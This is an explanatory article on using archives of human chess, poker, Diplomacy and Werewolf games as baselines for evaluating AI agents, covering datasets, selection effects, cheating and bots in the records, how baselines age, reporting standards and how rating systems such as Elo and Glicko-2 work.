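# Using archives of human strategic play as baselines for evaluating AI agents

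## What is an archive of human play, and how does it serve as a baseline?

An archive of human play is a record of games that people played against one another, usually online. It contains the moves or bets and the results, and for some games also the players' messages, their ratings and the time they took. Researchers use these archives to evaluate artificial intelligence (AI) agents, which are programs that choose their own actions in a game. Many recent agents are large language models, which receive the state of the game as text or images and output a move.

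An agent's result means little on its own. A program that wins 60% of its chess games may be strong or weak, depending on its opponents, and a program that breaks a fifth of its alliances may be treacherous or ordinary. The baseline is the figure, or set of figures, from human play that an evaluator compares the result with.

### The four games

Chess tests calculation. Both players see the whole board, and there is no luck involved. A game ends when a player is checkmated, resigns or runs out of time, or when the game is drawn.

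Poker tests decisions about risk when some of the cards are hidden. In no-limit Texas hold'em, the most prominent variant, each player receives two private cards, and five shared cards appear in stages over four rounds of betting. Two players must bet before they see their cards; the larger of these forced bets is the big blind. After that, each player in turn may fold (give up the hand), match the current bet, or raise it by anything up to all their chips. If everyone else folds, the last player takes the pot. Otherwise, those who remain show their cards and the best hand wins. A player with poor cards can therefore win by bluffing, which means betting as if the cards were good. Luck affects results more than skill does over a few hands, so players measure winnings over many, in big blinds per hundred hands (bb/100).

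Diplomacy is a game about alliances, and *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes its rules in detail. Seven players each run a European power of the early twentieth century and compete for 34 supply centres. A player wins by holding 18. Players write their orders secretly, and all the orders take effect at once. A unit can hold, move, carry an army across water, or support another unit, including a rival's. Most attacks need support, so players need each other, but nothing binds them to their promises. They can negotiate by message in press games but not in no-press games, where a support order still works as a signal of goodwill. Many games end in an agreed draw, for which some scoring systems split the points equally among the survivors and others split them by supply centres.

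Werewolf, also called Mafia, tests how well players lie and detect lies. A few players are secretly werewolves and know who the other werewolves are. The rest are villagers, who know only their own role. Each night the werewolves choose a victim, and each day the whole group argues and votes to eliminate a suspect. The villagers win by removing every werewolf, and the werewolves win once there are as many of them as villagers. Some villagers have special powers, such as learning each night whether one player is a werewolf.

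### What a record contains and what it omits

The free chess server Lichess publishes its rated games as text files. The sample game on its download page opens with the players' names, their ratings (2100 and 2000), the rating points each gained or lost, the opening, the time control and how the game ended. The moves follow, each with the time left on the player's clock, which the files have included since April 2017. White plays a thirteenth move with two seconds left and then loses on time. The sample also includes evaluations of each position by Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person, but only about 6% of the games have these.

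Such a file is a nearly complete account of what happened on the board, but it doesn't record what the players considered and rejected, or whether one of them was using a chess program. Lichess also reports that some results are wrong after a database outage in March 2021, and that before March 2016 some people managed to play rated games against themselves. Programs that play openly as programs carry the title "BOT", so an evaluator can remove their games.

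Poker never had a common notation of this kind, and Kim (2023) proposed one, the Poker Hand History (PHH) format, in *Recording and Describing Poker Hands*. A PHH file lists the forced bets, each player's starting chips, and every deal, bet and fold in order. One of PHH's *Motivational Examples* is a televised hand from 2009 in which three players start with 1,125,600, 2,000,000 and 553,500 in chips. Phil Ivey holds the ace of clubs and the two of diamonds, and the second player's cards are recorded as four question marks. Missing cards are the main gap in poker records, since players who fold seldom show what they held. Kim also points out that the well-known poker programs of the time all assumed equal starting stacks, which are rare at a real table, so an evaluator has to check that the human players and the agent faced the same problem.

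A game record from webDiplomacy, a site where people play *Diplomacy* online, lists every order each power gave, turn by turn. If the messages survive too, the record also shows who wrote what to whom, but not whether the writer meant it. A player who promises support and then attacks may have lied, or may have changed their mind later. The University of Maryland's *Diplomacy* dataset addresses this with labels that players gave each message as they sent or received it. Senders marked whether the message was truthful, and receivers marked whether it seemed truthful. The dataset contains 17,289 labelled messages from only 12 games.

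A Mafia transcript is mostly talk. The record of a forum game contains the public posts in order, the votes, the eliminations and, at the end, the full list of roles. The list makes some lies easy to verify, such as a werewolf's claim to be a villager. But a transcript doesn't record suspicions that players kept to themselves, it often lacks the werewolves' private discussion, and if the game was spoken, it omits tone of voice and facial expressions.

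### The main public archives

The largest archives differ enormously in size and in how easily a researcher can get them.

| Archive | Size | Period or release | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lichess, standard chess | 7.95 billion rated games | January 2013 to June 2026 | Open download, CC0 licence |
| *A Dataset of Poker Hand Histories*, human online hands | 21.6 million hands | 1 to 23 July 2009 | Open download |
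| IRC Poker Database | More than 10 million hands | 1995 to 2001 | Offered to researchers and hobbyists |
| webDiplomacy orders, without messages | 156,468 games | Released 2019 | On request, with a confidentiality agreement |
| webDiplomacy games used for Cicero | 125,261 games, 40,408 of them with messages | Used in 2022 | By research proposal to Meta |
| Diplomacy Betrayal Dataset | 500 alliances | Released 2016 | Open download, ODC-By licence |

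The chess files take up 2.51 terabytes compressed and about seven times that unpacked. Their licence waives all copyright and appears on *standard-chess-games* (2024), Lichess' own copy of the files on the data-sharing site Hugging Face.

The poker hands in *A Dataset of Poker Hand Histories* (2025) come from six sites or networks, including 8.3 million from PartyPoker and 1.3 million from Absolute Poker, at stakes from small to fairly high. All were played within 23 days of one summer, and poker strategy has changed since. The companion repository, uoftcprg's *phh-dataset* (2024), has the permissive MIT licence. The same download includes some 620 million hands from a competition between computer programs, which a careless user could mistake for human play. The older collection, the University of Alberta's *Michael Maurer's IRC Poker Database*, was recorded by a program that observed chat-room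 games. The players had no real money at stake, though many were serious students of poker and one later became world champion.

Diplomacy archives differ in whether they include players' messages as well as their orders. Paquette and colleagues collected 33,279 no-press games, which are played without messages, and 105,266 press games, whose messages the collection leaves out. It therefore shows alliances forming and collapsing but not the negotiations between players. The archive used to build Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy agent, does include messages. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes 12.9 million of them, from which webDiplomacy automatically redacted personal details. In its 2022 announcement, *CICERO*, Meta released the agent's code to everyone but asked researchers who wanted the data to submit a proposal.

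### Three uses of the logs

Evaluators most often use an archive as a scale of strength, to place the agent among human players. They might find that it is stronger than most club players, or about level with a winning poker regular. Chess servers make this convenient because every player already has a rating, computed from results against other rated players. Poker uses winnings in big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100), and Diplomacy uses a player's share of the points.

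An archive can also give the rate of some behaviour, such as how often people resign lost positions, bluff, or betray an ally. Calculating a rate requires a definition of the act and a count of the occasions on which it could have occurred. *Diplomacy Betrayal Dataset* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) defines both from the players' orders alone. Two players count as friends if they have exchanged at least two consecutive acts of support, over at least three seasons of game time and with no gap longer than five. A betrayal is a friendship followed by at least two attacks. This definition is clear enough to apply to an agent's games without change. However, the published file cannot give a human betrayal rate, because the researchers matched 250 betrayals with 250 similar friendships that lasted. Finding that rate requires counting every friendship in the full logs.

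The last use of an archive is to train a human model, a program that learns from the logs to predict what people would do. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) trained nine versions of one such model, Maia, each on chess players within a narrow band of ratings. A human model can stand in for people where no log exists, by predicting what they would do in a position no one has faced or by playing a thousand games overnight. Cicero used models of this kind to anticipate its opponents and write its messages.

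The substitute is imperfect, especially in complicated games. The Diplomacy model that Paquette and colleagues trained predicted the human's order for a single unit 61.3% of the time when given the correct orders for the preceding units, and a power's complete set of orders 23.5% of the time. Some of that shortfall is inevitable, since two sensible people often choose differently. But an evaluator who compares an agent with a human model is partly measuring the model's errors.

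### Archives, live matches and recruited players

Another way to evaluate an agent is to have it play people. Bakhtin and colleagues entered Cicero in 40 games of an online league between August and October 2022, against 82 different opponents. It averaged 25.8% of the points, and its opponents averaged 12.4%. An archive could not have produced that result, because Cicero's opponents reacted to what it wrote and did, while an archive contains only people's replies to other people. Once an agent makes a move that nobody in the archive made, the archive contains no record of how people would have continued that game.

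Testing an agent in live games takes many hours of people's time. Those 40 games took 72 hours, or up to about 430 hours of the opponents' time if all six stayed to the end of each game. *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, a later study by Stewart, Kummerfeld and colleagues, needed more than 200 human-player hours for two dozen games. Researchers who run live games can set the rules and the pace, as the Cicero league did by allowing five minutes for each round of negotiation, but they have less control over who plays. Live games also raise an ethical problem. Players in the league knew that the site took part in AI research, but nobody told them that a particular game included a program until the research was over. If they had known, they might have played differently, and the games would not have measured the same thing.

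Recruiting participants gives researchers the most control. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (Guo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) compares how people and language agents improve with practice. Thirty-two master's and doctoral students played 709 games of Four in a Row, a small version of Othello, and a puzzle about trapping a cat. None had played their game recently, and each completed at least 11 full games. Server logs rarely let researchers control for prior experience in this way, because a new account may belong to an experienced player. However, each game had only 9 to 12 players, all of them graduate students, and some seemed distracted. Guo and colleagues also left out chess and Go because they judged that these take too long to learn. I expect this limit to apply generally, because a laboratory can recruit novices but cannot give them the years of experience that many players in a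 chess archive have.

An archive costs almost nothing per game and covers more people than any study could recruit, but the evaluator has no control over the data. Players decided for themselves whether to play, whom to play and why, and these choices introduce selection effects.

### Why one average is not enough

A small budget can leave a benchmark with very few human players for comparison. In *GAMEBENCH*, Costarelli, Allen and colleagues (2024) tested language models on nine lesser-known games. Their human baseline was one of the benchmark's creators, joined by a friend for a game that needs teams. This person came out far ahead overall, but in the board game Santorini their rating was lower than that of a program choosing moves at random. Costarelli and colleagues called for a distribution of human strengths on each game.

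A larger sample does not solve the problem if the evaluator then reduces it to a mean, because groups with the same mean can behave very differently. Suppose ten people each form twenty alliances in Diplomacy. Eight of them betray one ally each and the other two betray sixteen each, which makes 40 betrayals in 200 alliances, or 20%. An agent that betrays four allies in twenty matches this average exactly but plays like none of the ten people. Now suppose everyone in a second group betrays three, four or five allies, and the average is again 20%. An agent that betrays eight allies in twenty betrays more than anyone in the second group, but in the first group it falls between the eight people who betrayed one ally and the two who betrayed sixteen.

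The example also shows why to count people rather than alliances. There are 200 alliances in each group but only ten people, and another thousand alliances from the same ten would reveal little about an eleventh person.

Even within one game, no single distribution describes how people play. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg give a mean Lichess rating of 1525, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000, and people at those extremes make very different decisions. In Diplomacy, results also depend on which country a player is assigned. In the games that Paquette and colleagues gathered, Turkey won outright 7.2% of the time and Italy 3.6%, while Austria was defeated in 48.1% of games and France in 25.7%. An agent that played Turkey disproportionately often would look better than it is, unless the evaluator compared those games with games people played as Turkey.

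## Whose play do the logs record?

Whether an agent's result looks ordinary or extreme depends on which people are in the archive. For a game to appear there, someone has to open an account, keep using it, find an opponent, choose a time limit or a stake, and play a game that the site saves and releases. People drop out at every step, and those who leave may play differently from those who remain, causing distortions called selection effects. A common one is skill-distribution mismatch, in which the archive covers a different range of skill from the one the evaluator is asking about.

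### From people to the archive

Membership figures are a poor guide to whose games fill an archive. *The Board Report* (2026), a quarterly summary from Chess.com, gives 252 million members at the end of March 2026. On an average day that quarter, 9.7 million users were active, or under 4% of the total, so most members contribute little or nothing to a given day's games. The rest have not necessarily quit, since someone who plays once a week is inactive on most days, and one person can hold several accounts.

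People who join a chess site also differ from the general population and from chess club members, so a claim about "average" play should specify the population. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) estimated that o3 (low), a language model of that year, would rate 758 on a scale tied to Chess.com ratings, which they called slightly above average. That average is for the site's users, many of them beginners, and a player of that strength would lose to most chess club members.

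Many newcomers soon leave. *On Quitting* (2017) found that about 90% of players of an online game had only one session, meaning a run of games without a long break, while some 85,000 others came back. According to the study, pooling the two groups can produce Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within each group disappears or reverses in the combined data. Similarly, if the players who betray most often quit early, an archive will show betrayal becoming rarer with experience even if no individual changes.

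Players who stay can play far more than the average person in an archive. *Quantifying human performance in chess* (2022) uses 123 million Lichess games played by 980,000 people from 2013 to 2016. Since each game has two players, that is about 250 games per person. *Investigating Experiential Effects in Online Chess using a Hierarchical Bayesian Analysis* (2025) includes 36 players rated 1700 to 1900 who played over 590,000 games of bullet chess, in which each side has one minute for the whole game. They averaged more than 16,000 games each, and together they played as much as about 2,350 average players from the earlier archive. The study chose these players, so their totals don't show how active people usually are.

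Game servers mostly pair people of similar strength. For *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) trained a model of human chess play on games between players of all levels. They found that even matches vastly outnumbered uneven ones, so they gave uneven games extra weight in training. This helps a model learn from the rare games but doesn't increase the number of people who played them. The shortage matters because players may be more cautious against a stronger opponent and more aggressive against a weaker one. An evaluator whose agent is much stronger than its opponents will find few records of people in the same situation.

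Researchers also select games by time limit. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg left out the fastest games because players in them often care more about the clock than about move quality. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) uses only blitz, with three to eight minutes per player, and only players rated 1100 to 2000. Tang and colleagues used only the longer rapid games. All of these projects model "human chess", but under different amounts of time pressure. An agent that thinks for a minute about each move has an advantage over any of these players.

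In poker, who chooses to play also depends on the stakes and the period. The chat-room hands of 1995 to 2001 involved no real money, while the hands from July 2009 came from paying customers. Bloomberg's *The Geniuses Who Invented the World’s Best Poker Bots* (2024) recounts that an unknown accountant from Tennessee won several million dollars at the 2003 World Series of Poker, and that online poker then grew explosively. The later archive therefore probably contains many people whom the earlier game would not have attracted.

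Finally, archive curators and researchers choose which games to keep. *Cultural transmission of move choice in chess* (2023) draws on Caissabase, a collection of about 5.6 million games by players rated 2000 or above, which therefore does not show how beginners play. Removing faulty and incomplete records and restricting the period to 1971–2019 left 3.4 million games by 77,956 players. For a set of leading online players, *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (2022) excludes games of fewer than ten moves and anyone with fewer than 950 games. Some Diplomacy projects discard weak players.

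Poker sites can also affect what players can save. USPoker's *GGPoker sets Dec. 1 for ban on PokerTracker 4, Hand2Note* (2026) reports that GGPoker would start scanning for banned software on 1 December 2026. Players use PokerTracker 4 to store and analyse their own hands. Future collections may contain fewer GGPoker hands unless the site supplies them another way.

### One archive, two averages

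Differences in how often people play can change a comparison with an AI agent even when every record is correct. Suppose an archive covers a hundred Diplomacy players, ninety who play casually and ten who play all the time.

| Group | Players | Games each | Total games | Games with a betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual players | 90 | 10 | 900 | 270 (30%) |
| Regulars | 10 | 300 | 3,000 | 300 (10%) |
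| Everyone | 100 | | 3,900 | 570 (14.6%) |

The average betrayal rate per game is 570 divided by 3,900, or about 14.6%. The average per player is 28%, because it weights each player equally, and 90% of players betray in 30% of their games while the other 10% betray in 10% of theirs. An agent that betrays in 20% of its games is therefore below the per-player average but above the per-game average.

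Both averages are correct. The first measures how often a betrayal occurs when someone plays a game on this server, which is what an opponent experiences. The second measures how often a typical member betrays. If a report gives only "the human rate", readers can't tell which average the agent exceeded.

The average per game also depends on fewer people than it seems to. Statisticians measure this with an effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here each player's weight is the number of games they played, so the effective sample size is 3,900² / (90 × 10² + 10 × 300²), or about 17. If individuals vary equally in both groups, the 100 players provide about as much information as 17 equally active ones would.

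The per-player average has a different weakness, which is that ten games are too few to measure one person's habits. Even if every casual player had the same 30% tendency to betray, chance alone would give their observed rates a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. An evaluator who plotted those rates would see some players who seemed to betray rarely and others who seemed to betray often, and might wrongly conclude that an agent at 50% was within the normal human range.

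### Reweighting by rating

Often neither average describes the people the evaluator has in mind. The remedy is to estimate the behaviour separately at each level of skill, and then combine the estimates in the proportions of the population of interest. If *b₁*, *b₂* and so on are the betrayal rates in successive rating bands, and *w₁*, *w₂* and so on are the shares of the target population in those bands, the baseline is

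*B = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + …*

with shares that add up to one. Within each band, the evaluator should average over players, so that one tireless regular does not determine the result.

Suppose the casual players in the example are all rated about 1300 and the regulars about 1700. The evaluator wants to compare the agent with the members of a club, 40% of whom are rated about 1300 and 60% about 1700. The baseline is 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 10% = 18%, slightly below the agent's 20%. If the club had equal numbers at both levels, the baseline would be 20%, the same as the agent's result. Because the choice of population can change the outcome of the comparison, the evaluator should choose the population before seeing the agent's result.

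Reweighting cannot represent players who are missing from the archive. Caissabase has no players rated below 2000, so no set of weights can turn it into a sample of beginners. An evaluator can extrapolate from neighbouring rating bands, but the result is a guess about unobserved players. Models of human play can hide such gaps because they produce a prediction for any rating. The model that Tang and colleagues trained puts everyone above 2000 in a single category, which covers both good amateurs and world champions.

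A subtler failure occurs when something other than skill determines who stays in the archive. Imagine a hundred newcomers, all rated 1500. Half of them betray in 40% of their games and half in 10%, so the average is 25%. Other players come to resent the heavy betrayers, and forty of those fifty leave before playing the minimum number of games the researcher requires. The ten who remain and the fifty light betrayers average 15%. Reweighting by rating doesn't correct this, because everyone has the same rating.

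The method therefore assumes that, among people with the same rating, those in the archive behave like those missing from it. If the full logs survive, evaluators can test part of this assumption by comparing the first few games of people who soon left with those of people who stayed. If the two groups differ, evaluators can include the early leavers or weight by length of membership as well. The comparison can't cover people who never joined, because they have no games in the logs.

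### Engines and bots in the records

Some of the play in archives of human games comes from software. In chess, the main problem is players who secretly consult an engine, a chess-playing program. Chess.com publishes the most detailed figures. *Fair Play Update* (2026) reports that the site closed 152,000 accounts for fair play violations in January 2026. It closed the accounts of 0.52% of that month's active users for cheating, up from 0.48% in December. For June, *Bears, Bullet, Brilliant* (2026) reports 148,623 closures and 46 million rating points refunded, or about 310 points per closure.

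These numbers count the accounts that the site caught, not the people who cheated or the games they spoiled. Someone caught on three accounts is counted three times, while a cheat who avoids detection is left out. Wrongful closures inflate the figure. *Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com* gives some evidence that they are rare. It reports that the site reviewed about 28,000 appeals in the first quarter of 2025 and granted 0.2% of them. But the company was reviewing its own decisions, and an overly strict appeals process would also produce a low success rate.

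Chess.com has also tried to estimate how much cheating it misses in Titled Tuesday, a series of prize tournaments for players with titles such as grandmaster. *Fair Play Team Estimates Cheating Rate In Titled Tuesday*, by TarjeiJS, reports that a statistical model put the share of cheats almost always below 2%, and that the site closed the accounts of 1.1% of participants over the year to March 2024. The model identifies players who do better than expected. Of the 674 players who did so at least once, 3.6% (about 24) had their accounts closed for cheating in the event, as did 0.7% (about 26) of the other 3,666. Roughly half of the cheats the site caught had therefore never done better than expected by the model's measure. The estimate covers a closely watched event for experts, so it may not apply to ordinary games.

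Selective cheating is especially hard to detect, and *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) notes that cheats often limit their use of the engine for this reason. *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026) simulates a 40-game match in which a player takes engine moves only in the hardest positions. A monitoring program had almost no chance of detecting the player who did this for five moves in 40, but a 15% chance at eight moves, 79% at twelve and 100% at twenty. Real detectors also use other evidence, but the simulation suggests that counts of closed accounts miss the lightest users of engines.

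How much cheating matters depends on the behaviour under study. If one player in 200 cheats, the average quality of play hardly changes. But if honest players find a certain kind of hard-to-find move 0.1% of the time and cheats find it 50% of the time, the rate in the archive will be 0.35%, more than three times the rate among honest players. An evaluator who uses rare, brilliant moves to identify inhuman play should therefore check whether the result holds after removing the closed accounts, and perhaps the most suspicious remaining ones.

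There is no comparable estimate of prevalence for online poker, only counts of suspects. *WPT Global Poker Bot Controversy* (Brzozowski, 2025) describes a forum user who identified more than 130 suspected bots on one site over four months. *AI Poker Bots* (Patrickson) reports that players flagged 2,587 suspected accounts at the site QQPK in October 2026, and that the site banned 724 accounts for automated play in its first sweep. Neither source includes the total number of players, so we can't calculate a rate from them. Patrickson also writes for a site that earns commissions from poker rooms. Poker rooms have mixed incentives because bots can keep tables busy, and Bloomberg found that some private clubs invited them for that reason.

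Bots don't need to sleep, so a small share of accounts can produce a large share of hands. If 1% of accounts are bots and each plays ten times as much as a person, bots fill about 9% of the seats in the archive. Older archives can contain bots too. Patrickson mentions a developer who ran a bot on PokerStars for nearly two years and wrote about it in 2009, the year of the largest open archive of human hands. Removing accounts that play implausibly long hours would help, though it would also remove some dedicated human players. It would not catch people who do their own clicking but follow a program's advice.

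### How baselines age

People also learn from programs legitimately, and this changes what counts as human play. The best evidence comes from the board game Go. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, and programs of this strength soon became available for study. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. The study used a strong Go program to estimate the chance of winning after each human move and after the program's top-rated move, and it rated the human decision higher when the gap between the two was smaller.

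Professionals made significantly better decisions after the arrival of superhuman programs. They also played more moves that were absent from earlier records, and these new moves became more closely associated with good decisions. This before-and-after comparison can't rule out every other cause, and amateurs may have changed less. Still, a baseline that ended in 2015 would now rank an agent too high among today's professionals and classify some moves as non-human even though people have since adopted them.

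The evidence for chess is weaker because it consists of opinions rather than measurements. *Mixture of Masters* (Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues, 2026) cites warnings from professionals that studying with engines makes everyone play alike, and supports them with a survey of expert players at 18 universities. Human chess was also changing before engines surpassed people. Games in Caissabase have become longer since the mid-1980s, perhaps because players lose early less often.

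Poker players now study with solvers, programs that compute approximate equilibrium strategies, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Most sites allow this between sessions. The open hands from July 2009 predate the solvers in common use today, so an agent that beats those players might not beat current players at the same stakes.

If an archive covers many years, the evaluator can calculate the baseline for each year and see how fast it changes. Recent games are usually the better comparison because older ones are more out of date, but more of today's players have access to strong programs, which they can use to study or to cheat. A single engine-like move may come from either. Older archives have less of this problem.

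### Standards for human baselines

Researchers who evaluate AI on other tasks face similar problems, and many report little about the people they tested. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, found a human baseline in 146 papers and none in 305. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks that combine images and text. Forty-nine gave a human baseline, but only one stated the participants' time limit and only one stated their screen resolution.

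Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) give the fullest general guidance in *Recommendations and Reporting Checklist for Rigorous & Transparent Human Baselines in Model Evaluations*. They derived a checklist from research on measurement, used it to review 115 existing baselines, and found these neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support firm claims about people and models. They recommend that evaluators define the population of interest, recruit a suitable and sufficiently large sample from it, give people and models comparable tasks and conditions, and report the uncertainty in both results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, similarly calls for evaluators to report the number and qualifications of participants, how they were recruited, and the test conditions.

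Such checklists do not specify which humans to choose. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, under the same conditions as the AI system, and reporting the percentage of them that the system outperforms. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of skill at designing experiments, uses a much more demanding baseline, the best human attempt at each task. Its 24 participants had relevant research experience and were paid to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours.

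Using the best attempt as the standard makes it depend on how many people try. If those people are a random sample, the best of two is on average at the 67th percentile of the population, and the best of ten at the 91st. The same applies to archives, where a record set by the strongest of a million chess players is a different standard from one set by the strongest of a hundred, even if both groups have the same distribution of skill.

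No server archive meets the proposal by Burnell and colleagues, since the players chose to take part and the logs seldom record their education. But evaluators can follow most of the reporting advice. For a chess baseline, that means stating the site, dates, time limit and range of ratings; the number of people as well as games; any minimum number of games per player; how the evaluator dealt with closed accounts; and whether the average is per player or per game. Giving the agent the same conditions as the people is harder. An evaluator can limit the agent to three minutes for a whole game if people had that limit, but a program may calculate far more than a person in that time.

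## What does a player's rating measure?

A rating summarizes a player's record in one number, so that the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score when they play each other. Most rating systems in use descend from one that Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, devised for the United States Chess Federation, which adopted it in 1960.

### From results to a number

In the Bradley-Terry model, every player has a strength, which is a positive number, and A's chance of beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. A player of strength 3 therefore beats a player of strength 1 three times in four. Odds multiply, so if A is a 3-to-1 favourite over B, and B is a 3-to-1 favourite over C, A must be a 9-to-1 favourite over C.

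Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. Let a player's rating be 400 times the base-10 logarithm of their strength, so that strength equals 10^(rating/400). Putting this into the formula for A's chance, and dividing top and bottom by A's strength, gives

*E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))*

where *d* is A's rating minus B's and *E* is A's expected score. A draw counts as half a win, so an expected score of 0.75 could mean winning three games in four, or winning half and drawing the rest. Equal players expect 0.5 each. A lead of 100 points gives 0.64, 200 points gives 0.76 and 400 points gives 0.91.

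After a game, each player's rating changes by *K(S − E)*, where *S* is the actual score (1, ½ or 0), *E* is the expected score, and *K* sets how fast ratings move. The international chess federation, FIDE, uses *K* values from 40 for newcomers down to 10 for top players.

When a player rated 1500 meets one rated 1700 and *K* is 20, the lower-rated player's expected score is 0.24. A win raises their rating by 20 × 0.76 = 15.2 points, so the new ratings are 1515.2 and 1684.8. A draw would raise it by 5.2 points and a loss would lower it by 4.8. If the player averages 0.24 against such opponents, these gains and losses cancel out over many games. If they average 0.40, their rating rises by about 3 points per game at first and keeps climbing until the expected score matches their results.

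These formulas use only the difference between the ratings. Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would leave every prediction and every update unchanged, which is why *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes Elo scores as defined only up to a constant. The zero point is a convention of the player pool, the set of people whose games against one another determine the ratings. If players from two pools never play each other, game results can't show how far apart the two scales are.

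### Glicko-2, Bradley-Terry and TrueSkill

Elo's formula treats a rating based on five games the same as one based on five thousand. Mark Glickman's Glicko system adds a rating deviation, which measures how uncertain the rating is. The deviation shrinks as someone plays and grows while they are inactive. Frisoni and colleagues rated their chess program with Glicko-2, the later version, starting from the default rating of 1500 and deviation of 350. They used two deviations on either side of the rating as the 95% interval, which for a new player runs from 800 to 2200.

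The deviation determines how much a result changes each player's rating. Suppose this newcomer beats an established player also rated 1500 but with a deviation of 50. Under the standard formulas, the newcomer gains about 175 points and the opponent loses about 5, because the result provides much more information about the newcomer's strength than about the opponent's. The newcomer's deviation falls to about 248. Glicko-2 also stores a volatility, which rises when a player's results are more erratic than their rating would predict. High volatility keeps the deviation from shrinking too far, so the rating can still follow changes in the player's strength.

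Elo and Glicko process games in order, while a Bradley-Terry fit takes all the results together and finds the strengths that make them most probable. If A won three of four games against B, and B won three of four against C, the fit rates A 191 Elo points above B, and B 191 above C. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) show in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* that each Elo update is a small step towards ratings that would have made the latest result more probable. Fitting all the results at once suits a program that never changes, but it suits people less well because a loss someone had as a beginner counts as much as last week's win.

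Microsoft's TrueSkill extends the idea to teams and to games with many players. It stores an estimate of each player's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate. It assumes that a player's performance in one game is their skill plus random variation, and that a team's performance is the sum of its members' performances. After each game, it adjusts every estimate to make the actual finishing order more probable. It can treat a game of Diplomacy as a contest between seven one-player teams. The model suits Werewolf less well, because a plain sum favours the villagers, who outnumber the werewolves. Separating the contributions of two teammates takes many games with changing teams.

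| System | What it stores for each player | Where it is in use |
|---|---|---|
| Elo | Rating | FIDE and the US Chess Federation, each with its own rules; Board Game Arena, modified |
| Glicko | Rating and deviation | Chess.com; the Free Internet Chess Server (FICS) |
| Glicko-2 | Rating, deviation and volatility | Lichess |
| TrueSkill | Estimated skill and uncertainty | Yucata, a board-game site, separately for each game |
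| Bradley-Terry | Strength, refitted from all results | Game Arena, a contest between AI models |

Poker players have no comparable public rating.

### Why one person has several ratings

Someone who plays on Lichess, on Chess.com and in FIDE tournaments belongs to three rating pools, each with its own starting values, update rules and opponents. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg reported a mean Lichess rating of 1525, which is close to the site's starting value of 1500 and probably reflects that value more than the users' skill. Lichess also rates each speed of play separately, so one person can have several ratings there.

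Ratings from one pool can be converted to another using data on people who play in both. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, used such players' ratings from the website ChessGoals to fit straight lines between Lichess, US Chess Federation and FIDE ratings. Higher ratings in one pool went with higher ratings in the others, and the lines fitted well by eye. The paper gives no figure for the error. It didn't need one to show that conversion preserves the order of players, but an evaluator who wants to convert a Lichess rating of 1800 into a FIDE rating would need one.

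Converting an individual's rating from one pool to another is necessarily imprecise. Suppose the line used to convert ratings between two pools were exactly right, and each of a person's two ratings had a standard error of 60 points. The difference between the converted rating and the actual one would have a standard deviation of 85 points, so about one person in twenty would be off by more than 170. In practice, the line also adds error, because people who hold ratings in several pools are keener than most players and because the pools drift over time.

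### Inflation and deflation

When both players have the same *K*, the winner gains exactly as many points as the loser gives up, so the total in a closed pool never changes. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) uses this fact in its analysis. If everyone in such a pool improves equally, the result is deflation, in which the ratings stay the same but a rating of 1500 comes to represent better play than before.

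Real pools are open, so players bring points in when they join and take points out when they quit. Suppose 100 newcomers, each rated 1500, join a pool of 1,000 players, lose 200 points each and quit. They leave behind 20,000 points, which raises the remaining players' ratings by an average of 20 points although nobody plays any better. A beginner who joins at 1500, improves to 1900 and then quits takes 400 points out of the pool, which lowers the remaining players' average rating.

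Rating rules also create and destroy points. Under Glicko, a newcomer can gain 175 points by beating an opponent who loses only 5. The US Chess Federation sets a minimum rating of 100, so a player already at 100 loses no points after a defeat. Chess.com refunds points to people who lost to cheats. These effects can offset one another, so a pool's average rating may stay level for years while its standard of play changes. This is another reason to state the dates of a human baseline.

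### Is strength a single number?

All these systems assume that one number per player is enough to predict results. Tang, Wang and Jin tested the Bradley-Terry version of this assumption on eight sets of results, including online chess games by 185,000 players. They split each set at random into two parts and estimated ratings from each. If the model were true, the first part's ratings would not help to explain the second part's results once the second part's own ratings were taken into account. The first part's ratings helped in all eight sets, and for chess the probability of such a result under the model was below one in ten billion.

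With so much data, however, a test can detect departures too small to matter. Tang, Wang and Jin therefore also compared how well different systems predicted the next game. On their measure of error, pure guessing scores 0.693 and lower is better. For chess, Elo scored 0.639, Glicko 0.635 and TrueSkill 0.631. A system that gives each player a list of numbers, so it can represent players who do well against particular opponents, scored 0.639, no real improvement on Elo. Most people play too few games for a system to estimate so many numbers accurately. The more complex system did predict better than the simpler ones on data from the card game Hearthstone, which covered only 27 competitors with over 4,600 games each.

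A single rating can rank players wrongly even when one player is favoured against all the others. Bertrand and colleagues give an example in which A beats both B and C 51% of the time, while B beats C 99% of the time. If all three meet equally often, Elo rates B highest, because B beats C almost every time and so collects more points than A.

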